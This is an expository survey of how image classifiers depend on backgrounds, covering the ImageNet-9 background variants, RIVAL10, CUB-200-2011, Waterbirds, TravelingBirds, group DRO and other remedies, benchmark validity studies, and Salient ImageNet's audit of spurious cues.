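| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | background and outline |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | object alone |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class | effect of cutting and pasting |
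| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class | object with an uninformative background |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class on the list | object with a consistently wrong background |

Only-BG-T fills the gap left by the removed object with a repeated strip of background. A neural network could have filled it more convincingly, but the researchers did not use one because it might have learned that insects often appear on flowers and painted an insect into the gap.

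Networks trained only on one of the three versions without an object reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on unedited photographs, where guessing gives 11%. The scenery's contribution is large, but somewhat smaller than the comparison with 11% suggests. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, apparently because the size of the covered patch indicates the size of the object.

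### The background gap

The *background gap* is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain pasted objects with the same rough edges, so the gap should come from the class of the background. It was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone, using every ImageNet photograph of those classes.

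Two designs appear in both groups, which allows a direct comparison. Xiao and colleagues trained the nine-class versions themselves and took the ImageNet versions ready-trained:

| Network | Training labels | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 1,000 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
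| Wide ResNet | 9 | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |

The researchers concluded that training on all of ImageNet makes networks less dependent on backgrounds, but they could not explain why. Narrower labels accounted for little of the reduction, since a network trained on 144 labels had a gap only 2.3 points smaller than one trained on the same photographs with nine labels. Training on more photographs made no noticeable difference.

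The other columns of the table show that a smaller gap did not mean fewer mistakes when the background was wrong. On random backgrounds, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was hardly better than the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes, and the ImageNet-trained Wide ResNet was worse than its nine-class counterpart. The ImageNet-trained models had smaller gaps because they did worse on Mixed-Same. They do seem to use the background less, since the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 17.8% on Only-BG-T and the nine-class ResNet-50 scored 43.6%.

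Because the classes are broad, Mixed-Same may move a duck from a pond to a garden hedge from another photograph of a bird. Any help the pond gave in recognising the duck is then lost in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the gap doesn't count it. The gap measures how much a network gains from scenery typical of birds in general, and captures little of the benefit from habitat cues that separate one species from another.

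### The worst background for each object

Testing on random backgrounds measures a network's average performance. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case, which they call an adversarial background. They pasted each object onto many backgrounds and checked whether any made a nine-class ResNet-50 predict the background's class instead of the object's. At least one background did so for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

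The 87.5% is the share of objects that the network misclassified on at least one background in the whole collection, so it can be high even if each background rarely causes an error. With 1,000 candidate backgrounds that each caused an error 0.2% of the time, independently, about 86% of objects would be misclassified at least once. The 87.5% matters if somebody can choose the background to cause a mistake. For an ordinary user, the 52% is more worrying, because it means that some real scenes mislead the network about half the time, whatever object is in front of them. Such scenes are rare, and most insect backgrounds misled the network far less often.

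### Misled and helped

Xiao and colleagues also sorted photographs by how the answers of a network trained on the smaller, original ImageNet-9 set changed. They counted a photograph as requiring its background if the network classified the whole photograph correctly but was wrong once the object stood on a random background. About 35% of photographs met this definition. They counted the background as fooling the network if it was wrong about both the whole photograph and the background alone but right about the object on a random background. Only 3% of photographs fell into that group.

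Backgrounds corrected more than ten times as many answers as they spoiled, which can be cited as evidence that context is useful. The same 35% can also be cited as evidence of a shortcut, because the object was in the picture both times and the network failed to recognise it when the background changed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on which photographs one treats as normal. The ImageNet test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so their backgrounds nearly always fit the object, and a network that uses them will mostly gain. In Mixed-Rand, the backgrounds fit only by chance.

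Accuracy on Only-FG, where the object stands on plain black, gives separate estimates of how much a matching background helps and how much a random one hurts. The network in question scored 63.2% on black, 73.8% on a background of the right class and 53.6% on a random one, so matching backgrounds added about 11 points and random ones removed about 10. A ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set scored 84.1%, 89.9% and 75.6%, a gain of about 6 points and a loss of 8.5. The split is approximate, because black is itself an odd background and may lower accuracy, but in both networks the background gap clearly includes both a gain from matching backgrounds and a loss from random ones.

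The same figures suggest that 35% is too high an estimate of how many photographs need their backgrounds. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on unedited photographs and 32 points lower on Mixed-Rand. It was already 12 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the new background still came from the right class. Part of that 12-point loss must come from ragged edges and missing bits of the object, and part from the loss of more specific scenery, such as the duck's pond. A random background can also push the network towards a wrong answer, so a photograph may count as requiring its background even when the network would have classified it correctly with no background.

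### Training on random backgrounds

Training on random backgrounds might make a classifier rely less on the background. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the Mixed-Rand version of the training set, where the background carries no information about the label. They report a gain of 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand test images, though their full results table gives accuracies of 53.6% without this training and 71.5% with it, a gain of 17.9 points. On Mixed-Next the gain was 22.3 points. The background gap disappeared, with accuracies of 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand.

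On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. A network trained on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds still matched the labels, scored 75.0% on ordinary photographs. Training on cut-outs therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points lost, and removing the information in the background for about 2.

This changes the estimate of how often backgrounds must fit before the ordinary network is the better choice. Suppose some photographs have fitting backgrounds and the rest have random ones. If Mixed-Same images represent the fitting photographs, the ordinary network does better only when these make up more than 88% of the total. If unedited photographs represent them, the threshold falls to about 59%. The second comparison is biased toward the ordinary network on the fitting photographs and against it on the others, which are still cut-outs. Neither threshold is reliable, and the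 gap between them shows how much the editing itself can affect a conclusion.

Better editing has since removed most of this drawback. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut out objects with newer segmentation models and filled the holes left behind, so that no background contained its original object. During training they pasted the objects onto these backgrounds at varying sizes and positions, and mixed in ordinary photographs. The gain in ordinary ImageNet accuracy depended on the network and the rest of its training. One network's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.5%, while two others with stronger training recipes did not improve. The difference in accuracy between original and random backgrounds on ImageNet-9 also shrank for all the vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

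Accuracy depends heavily on the details of the method. A small vision transformer trained on objects pasted crudely over other photographs reached only 31.3% on ImageNet. Varying the objects' size raised accuracy to 43.0%, removing the old objects from the backgrounds raised it to 68.7%, and mixing in ordinary photographs raised it to 81.2%. The full method reached 81.4%, compared with 79.1% for the same network trained without any pasting. A classifier can evidently become less dependent on backgrounds and also more accurate on ordinary photographs.

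### Noise instead of a new scene

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves edges around it, and the new background adds evidence for another class. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by keeping each object in its original background and adding random noise to one region at a time. Its dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid workers outlined the object in each.

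Let a_fg be a network's accuracy when the noise covers the object, a_bg its accuracy when the noise covers the background, and ā the average of the two. The *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has an ā of 80% and an RFS of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Positive values mean that the network depends more on the object than on the background. Dividing by the largest difference possible for that ā allows a fair comparison between networks that tolerate noise well and networks that don't.

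Most networks relied more on the object than on the background overall, but this varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, noise in the background often degraded performance more than noise on the object. In the photographs where the networks focused least on the object, heatmaps highlighted water behind ships, and branches and feeders around birds.

Adversarial training exposes a network to tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes, and is meant to make the network more reliable. Unexpectedly, ResNets trained this way had the lowest RFS of all the groups, so they depended relatively more on the background than ordinary ResNets did.

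Moayeri and colleagues call the view that spurious features are always harmful "incomplete", citing earlier work in which removing such features lowered accuracy. Their own measurements can't show whether the water behind a ship is a harmful cue. Adding noise to the water shows that a network uses it, but doesn't put the ship against a background without water, as Mixed-Rand might.

### Networks of 2025 and 2026

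Recent networks still show a background gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image networks, each trained by a different method on about 92 million captioned pictures. A simple classifier on top of each network was trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. The three scored 96 to 97% on ordinary test images, 89 to 91% on Mixed-Same and 77 to 80% on Mixed-Rand. The gaps between the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand scores, 11 to 12 points, are only slightly smaller than those of the nine-class ResNets of 2020. The paper reports drops of 17 to 19 points because it subtracts the Mixed-Rand accuracy from the accuracy on original photographs, and so includes the damage from cutting and pasting.

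Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%. The objects and backgrounds came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, such as sky, grass and buildings, and used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way of giving each object a different background. Li then tested the other half on this pairing with new photographs.

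This design avoids the main objection to the 87.5%, because the backgrounds were chosen once for a whole class, using other networks and other photographs. To check for damage from pasting, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. A badly chosen background therefore lowers accuracy even when it was not tailored to the network, though by only 6.6 points on average.

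The drop in accuracy varied widely between objects. On the photographs that Li used to choose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. For dogs, it fell by at most about 2 points on any background. The drop was smaller for classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy and for those trained on more than the standard ImageNet collection.

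In Li's tests, no background clearly raised accuracy above plain grey, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that a fitting background did better than black. Li's backgrounds may have lacked much of what makes a real scene informative, because each was a square of a single material, such as grass or sky, with no other objects. Li's tests also don't establish why some pairings of object and background are so hard to classify. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, so it isn't unusual to see the two together. The network may struggle with this pairing because a wall of windows makes the wings hard to pick out, which would have little to do with what it has learned about where airplanes belong.

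*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports tests of networks that learn from images and text, using 23,176 composites of birds with the bird's size and position held fixed. Moving a bird from the wrong type of background to its usual one raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving a bird away from its usual type lowered it in all 12. The paper cautions that traces of the pasting and variation between scenes limit what one can conclude about causes. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a similar dependence on the background as pervasive in the recognition of human actions, including in language models that take video as input.

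ImageNet-9 is still widely used, although it is a weak benchmark for comparing remedies. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tested 72 networks on it and distinguished two reactions to a new background that a single gap combines. A network may become less confident about the object, possibly because the object is harder to see, or it may switch to the class that the new background suggests. Switching is better evidence that the network uses the background to predict the label.

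## Birds pasted onto water and forest: CUB-200-2011 and Waterbirds

ImageNet-9 puts all birds in one class, so it cannot show how surroundings help to tell species apart. Research on bird species often uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs, or test sets built from birds cut out of those photographs. In Waterbirds, the best known of these test sets, a script assigned each bird a background of either water or forest.

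### Two hundred species, described without their habitat

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. The researchers took the list of species from an online field guide and the photographs from Flickr. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the photographs, drew a box around each bird and marked the position of 15 body parts. They also answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird's appearance, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. The dataset includes an outline of every bird, which makes it easy to cut the birds out of the photographs. The version distributed through the software library TensorFlow has 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

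None of the attributes describes the surroundings. Wah and colleagues based them on an online tool for identifying birds and call them all "visual in nature". Most concern the colour, pattern or shape of one part, and the rest describe the whole bird, for example its size. A worker could record a yellow belly but had nowhere to record that the bird was swimming or sitting at a feeder. The photographs still show the surroundings, because people photograph birds where they find them.

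CUB's main task is to name the species from the full photograph by any method, so no cue counts as spurious, and a network may recognise a bittern by its reeds. The dataset's report mentions the background only as one reason, along with lighting and pose, why photographs of the same species differ. The 2011 baseline classified 10.3% of the test photographs correctly. By 2020, a standard network in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reached 82.5%.

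The attributes roughly indicate how well a description of the bird alone can identify its species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the recorded attributes alone, without images. The best classified 37.5% of the test birds correctly, whereas widely used networks that predict attributes first and then the species exceed 70%.

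Part of the difference comes from poor labels. Only one worker described each bird, and these descriptions match the typical description of the species on only about 82% of the attributes. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy with which they could predict the species from its attribute scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the information about the species had evidently come from outside the patch that shows the attribute. It may have come from the background or from other parts of the bird, which the audit does not separate.

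### How Waterbirds is made

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to control how often the background matches the bird. They first reduced CUB's 200 species to two labels, "waterbird" and "landbird". Waterbirds are the birds they class as seabirds (gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, albatrosses, fulmars, pelicans, cormorants, frigatebirds, puffins and auklets) or waterfowl (mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other bird is a landbird.

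They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs of places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. This produces four groups of very different sizes, with the counts that *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* lists:

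| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% |

The test set contains CUB's 5,794 test birds on new backgrounds. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, has 1,199 images, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026). In both sets, landbirds and waterbirds are each split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the label.

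Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set to measure accuracy in the rare groups reliably, but they weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this average, even though it would misclassify every image in two of the groups, which make up half of the test set. A network whose only errors were on 40% of the waterbirds on land would lose only half a percentage point. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* counts every test image equally, so its averages are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

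### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. This is common practice, but Caltech's CUB page warns that the dataset overlaps with ImageNet, so the pretraining images may include the original photos of some test birds. With standard training, the network reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, 2.3 points above the rule that uses only the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

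Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what training minimises. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence. Group DRO computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the objective in a simple form:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summed over the images i in group g.

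θ stands for the network's parameters, g for one of the four groups and n_g for the number of training images in that group. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 in every other group. The average over all images is only about 0.07, so standard training has little to improve. Group DRO works to reduce the loss of 2.0, which it can do only by improving on waterbirds on land.

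The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an image from it and raises the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss on that image. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one and updates the network, with the size of the update proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gradually gain influence. Sagawa and colleagues found that this takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

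Group DRO did not help at first. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and the standard network had at least 99.9% training accuracy even in its worst group. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, so it has little left to reduce once the loss is close to zero in every group. But the network had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked for similar birds in the test set.

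The remedy was strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. One form adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. When Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty 10,000 times stronger, the network could no longer fit all the training images. Standard training then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training images and fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on the test images. With the same penalty, group DRO reached 97.5% on the training images and 84.6% on the test images.

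Stopping early had a similar effect. After one pass through the training set instead of 300, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% with standard training and 86.0% with group DRO. Average accuracy stayed high for both methods, though group DRO lost one to three points across the paper's three datasets. With standard training, the network seems to learn the background first and most of the exceptions much later. However, waterbirds on land are rare both because few waterbirds appear on land and because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, so the background may not explain the whole failure.

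Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the smaller group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose by 5.9 points to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell.

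Much of this improvement depends on information that is often missing in practice. Somebody must decide in advance that the background is the cue to worry about, then label it in every training image. *Just Train Twice* avoids the need to label the training images. It trains a standard network briefly, finds the training images that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network that sees those images more often. Across four datasets, including Waterbirds, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. But Liu and colleagues still needed background labels for the validation set to tune the method. The validation set is also balanced, whereas a real one would normally be as skewed as the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge.

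### A category defined by where birds live

"Waterbird" is an ecological category. The 17 kinds on the list all live on or near water. Zoologists class guillemots as seabirds and do not class grebes or loons as waterfowl. The boundary is rough, since CUB's kingfishers count as landbirds although many kingfishers dive for fish.

Water can be called a spurious cue in Waterbirds, even though living by water is almost the definition of "waterbird", because the background is no longer evidence of where the bird lives. A cormorant in a CUB photograph has the sea behind it because cormorants fish there. In Waterbirds, a script puts the same cormorant in front of water with a probability of 95% in the training set and 50% in the test set, although nothing about cormorants changes between the two. In the terms of Steinmann and colleagues, the benchmark replaces a world-induced correlation with a sampling-induced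 one, which its designers chose to break in the test set.

The pasting also removed habitat information from the original photographs. A photograph of a meadowlark may have shown a meadow, and one of a woodpecker a tree trunk. In Waterbirds, both birds appear in bamboo or broadleaf forest, and either forest counts as a matching background. CUB's birds are mostly North American and few live in bamboo forests, so many of the 3,498 landbirds on land are probably in the wrong habitat for their species. Similarly, a lake counts as a matching background for an albatross, which is a seabird.

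The cut-outs may retain some evidence of the original habitat. A swimming duck's outline ends at the surface of the water, so once pasted onto a forest, the duck presumably has no legs and a flat underside. A network could learn that flat undersides mean "waterbird". That would be a core feature by the definition used here, since it belongs to the bird's pixels, even though the flat shape comes from the water that was cut away.

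A high worst-group score on Waterbirds is good evidence that a network can recognise the type of bird when the background is uninformative. The score doesn't show whether a network for real photographs should ignore the background. As with the cows and camels, that depends on how often the background indicates the right type of bird where the network is used, and in Waterbirds this share is set by hand. At a harbour it might be above 95%, and in a town where gulls nest on roofs it might be far lower. Measuring what real habitats contribute requires experiments on CUB's original photographs, with and without their surroundings.

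The low worst-group scores are still a serious concern for anyone who favours using habitat, because waterbirds such as mallards also walk on lawns. If a network trained on real photographs relied on water as heavily as these networks did, it would often misclassify mallards on lawns, even with the whole bird in view.

### Extra birds and mislabelled birds

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found two faults in Waterbirds. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could show a landbird in front and waterbirds behind it. Some landbirds were also mislabelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, likely in part because the waterbird name "tern" also occurs in "Western Meadowlark" and "Eastern Towhee", two landbirds in CUB. The researchers removed the images with extra birds by hand, corrected the labels and released the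 corrected dataset.

The extra birds show how hard it is to keep a background free of information about the label. Because lakes attract ducks, some photographs of lakes contain them, and using these photographs as backgrounds restored part of the natural link between waterbirds and water.

On the corrected dataset, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compare this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported and attribute the increase to the repairs. This probably overstates the effect of the repairs, because they reran standard training only on the corrected images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports 74.9% for standard training on a training set with the original group sizes, using random crops and flips and a different stopping rule. Changes in the training procedure may therefore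 explain well over half of the increase.

Group DRO's advantage is also smaller on the repaired dataset, where it scored 89.3% in the worst group. Its average accuracy was 94.4%, almost the same as the 94.0% for standard training. MaskTune, the paper's own method, scored 86.4% in the worst group and 93.0% on average without any background labels. It covers the region of each training image that the network relied on most, whether bird or scenery, then trains for one more pass to make the network use other cues. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prefer this to discarding the background because people also use context to recognise objects.

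### A coffee shop behind a cuckoo

Koh and colleagues made a harsher test from CUB, called TravelingBirds, which keeps all 200 species. In the training set, each species appears on its own type of scene, chosen at random from Places. For the test set, they shuffled which species goes with which scene. For example, black-billed cuckoos appear only on forest paths in training and only in coffee shops in the test.

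The backgrounds in TravelingBirds, unlike those in Waterbirds, are not chosen to suit the birds. A coffee shop has no bearing on where cuckoos live, so the cue is almost certainly spurious. The Waterbirds training set includes 240 images in which the background contradicts the label. The TravelingBirds training set has none, so a network cannot learn from the labels whether "black-billed cuckoo" refers to the bird or the path behind it.

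A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 17.5% of the ordinary CUB photographs. Some of the increase must come from the cutting and pasting itself, but it is unclear how much, because Koh and colleagues do not report a test with birds pasted onto their usual scenes. The network still classified 37.3% of the images correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, so it had learned a good deal about the birds.

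Koh and colleagues tested whether a *concept bottleneck model* would do better. Such a network first predicts attributes, such as wing colour, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. They used 112 of CUB's attributes and gave every bird of a species the same values, by majority vote. The error on TravelingBirds was 48 to 50%, depending on how they trained the model, compared with 20 to 24% on ordinary photographs. These models were slightly worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs but much better when the scenes changed. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared in many types of scene during training, and the network was less likely to associate them with any one type.

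Changing the background also made attribute predictions less accurate. The share of wrong attributes rose from about 3% on ordinary photographs to about 7% on TravelingBirds. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggests a possible reason. If every bird of a species has the same attribute values, a network can predict "curved beak" from anything that reveals the species, including the background. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *AIM* (2025), which trains networks to mask parts of the image.

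### Which benchmarks can compare remedies?

By 2024, researchers had tested dozens of remedies on Waterbirds and similar datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that a good score on one of these datasets often does not predict a good score on another. The paper began with results from Yang and colleagues (2023), in which the best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in contexts such as grass, rock or water. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

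Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

- **ERM failure.** A network with standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem to fix.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and differently from those that don't.

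The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, for how much the spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of a task:

K = log [ P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_RW) / P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_ERM) ].

X_wg and Y_wg are the images and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network with standard training. M_RW is the same network trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land in Waterbirds counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Each P is the probability that a network assigns to the correct labels. K is near zero if reweighting makes little difference and large if it makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, which means the correlation was a major source of difficulty.

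A correlation between background and label only matters if the network can use it, which a simple count of how often they coincide doesn't measure. Bell and colleagues checked that K reflects this by adding noise to Waterbirds. K fell when the noise covered the backgrounds, which made the shortcut less useful, and rose when it covered the birds.

To score convergent validity, they took pairs of benchmarks and measured how well the methods' worst-group accuracies correlated. They then checked how quickly this agreement declined as the difference in K grew. A score of 0.41 means that the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. The table gives their results for five benchmarks, with the first two requirements measured as standard deviations in percentage points:

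| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, standard training | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds meets all three requirements and ties with Citybirds for the highest convergent validity score. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds themselves, using the Waterbirds script but replacing water and forest with urban and rural scenes. The two datasets were almost certain to agree because they contain the same kind of cut-out birds in groups of the same sizes, and this probably raises both scores.

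The original photographs in ImageNet-9 fail all three requirements for ranking remedies. Bell and colleagues used them without background labels, so the methods had only the nine classes to use as groups. They did not test Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand, the versions that show how far a network depends on the background, so the result does not discredit the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. The boundary between passing and failing is also a matter of judgement. On discriminative power, Animals vs. Plants passes with a spread of 2.96 points, while ImageNet-9 fails with 2.16.

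In tests run by Bell and colleagues, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for simple reweighting and 84.8% for group DRO. These differences are so small that ranking first on Waterbirds is a poor guide to what will work elsewhere. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for one's own data and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this gave the best result on five of eight datasets.

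Bell and colleagues' requirements concern how well a benchmark compares methods once someone has declared a cue spurious. They do not test whether the cue should count as spurious, which Bell and colleagues note may depend on the context. Waterbirds can therefore be a valid benchmark by their standards even though water is good evidence for waterbirds in nature.

### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

Waterbirds remains in regular use, and some of the newer remedies change only a small part of the network. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits a network already trained on Waterbirds, and reports that ten cleaned images were enough to substantially reduce its dependence on the background. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, use the dataset to test a way of removing unwanted information while a network runs. The network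 represents an image as a list of numbers h, and they look for a direction v that corresponds to the unwanted cue. They then subtract the part of h that lies along v, replacing h with h − (vᵀh)v. They also test whether this reduces accuracy on images that never contained the cue. Janouskova and colleagues also report a Waterbirds score for their method, which recognises the object and the scene separately.

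*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* shows how much older methods depend on the 240 training images that break the pattern, by comparing methods on the full training set and on a version without those images. Its own method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to find the bird, using 287 images with roughly marked birds. It then fills the hole each bird leaves and pastes the birds onto other backgrounds. DFR retrains only the last layer of a network on data with balanced groups. Chang and colleagues' method edits the training images using the birds' exact outlines.

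| Method | Worst-group accuracy, full training set | Without the 240 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | about 92% |

Group DRO and DFR cannot give more weight to waterbirds on land if the training data contain none. Without the exceptions, Group DRO did no better than standard training, and DFR did much worse. The two methods that edit the images still worked because they create the missing combinations. But they require someone to decide beforehand that the bird matters and the background does not, since this can no longer be learned from the training data.

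The same paper tested three large models that had not trained on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects, had 38.0%. Both scored far below a ResNet-50 with standard training on the full dataset. These models did not learn from the 95% match between birds and backgrounds that the script creates, so they may have learned to associate waterbirds with water from ordinary photographs. The unusual label "waterbird" and the pasted images could also have caused mistakes. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and did significantly worse without that instruction.

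## Flowers beside insects and feeders beside hummingbirds: cues found inside ImageNet

Waterbirds' designers knew which cue to test because they had put it there. ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels and more than a million photographs, came with no list of cues. One way to make a list is to train a network on the photographs, look for the patterns it uses most and ask people what those patterns are. Two research groups did this and produced different lists, partly because they disagreed about which cues were worth listing.

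### From a neuron to a question for people

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, looked at the last layer but one of a ResNet-50. For each image this layer produces 2,048 numbers, one per neuron, and a neuron's number tends to be high when a particular pattern is in the picture. The network's score for a label is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The importance of neuron j for label i is therefore

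(average value of neuron j) × (weight of neuron j for label i),

with the average taken over the training images to which the network gives label i. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each label. They used an adversarially trained network, because its neurons tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

Paid workers then looked at the five images in which a neuron's value was highest. Each image came with a heatmap of the region the neuron responded to and a copy in which an algorithm had strengthened the pattern the neuron responded to. The altered copy helps when the heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers labeled the highlighted region as part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and the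 majority label was used.

The study covered 232 labels with five neurons each, or 1,160 pairs of label and neuron. The workers judged 160 pairs (13.8%) spurious, and these belonged to 93 of the labels. All five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Singla and Feizi had favoured labels on which networks did especially well or badly, so the sample could have been unusual. But the share hardly changed when *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) added the other 768 labels, and 630 of 5,000 pairs (12.6%) were spurious. Both studies probably missed many cues, since they inspected only five neurons per label and a heatmap cannot show a cue that has no particular place in the image.

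Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to test other networks. For each pair they took the 65 images with the highest values, 52,521 different images in all, and added noise where the heatmap was strong. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drake (male duck) images. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

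Over all labels, they found that noise in spurious regions did about as much damage as noise in core regions, and concluded that networks do not distinguish between the two. But the test had applied the two kinds of noise to different sets of images, and the core and spurious masks could overlap. Singla and colleagues repeated it on one set of images, with larger core masks and with everything outside them treated as the surroundings. A ResNet-50 then lost 35 points when the core was noisy and 8 when the surroundings were, so it did distinguish between them. The drake is therefore not typical, though it may still be a bad case.

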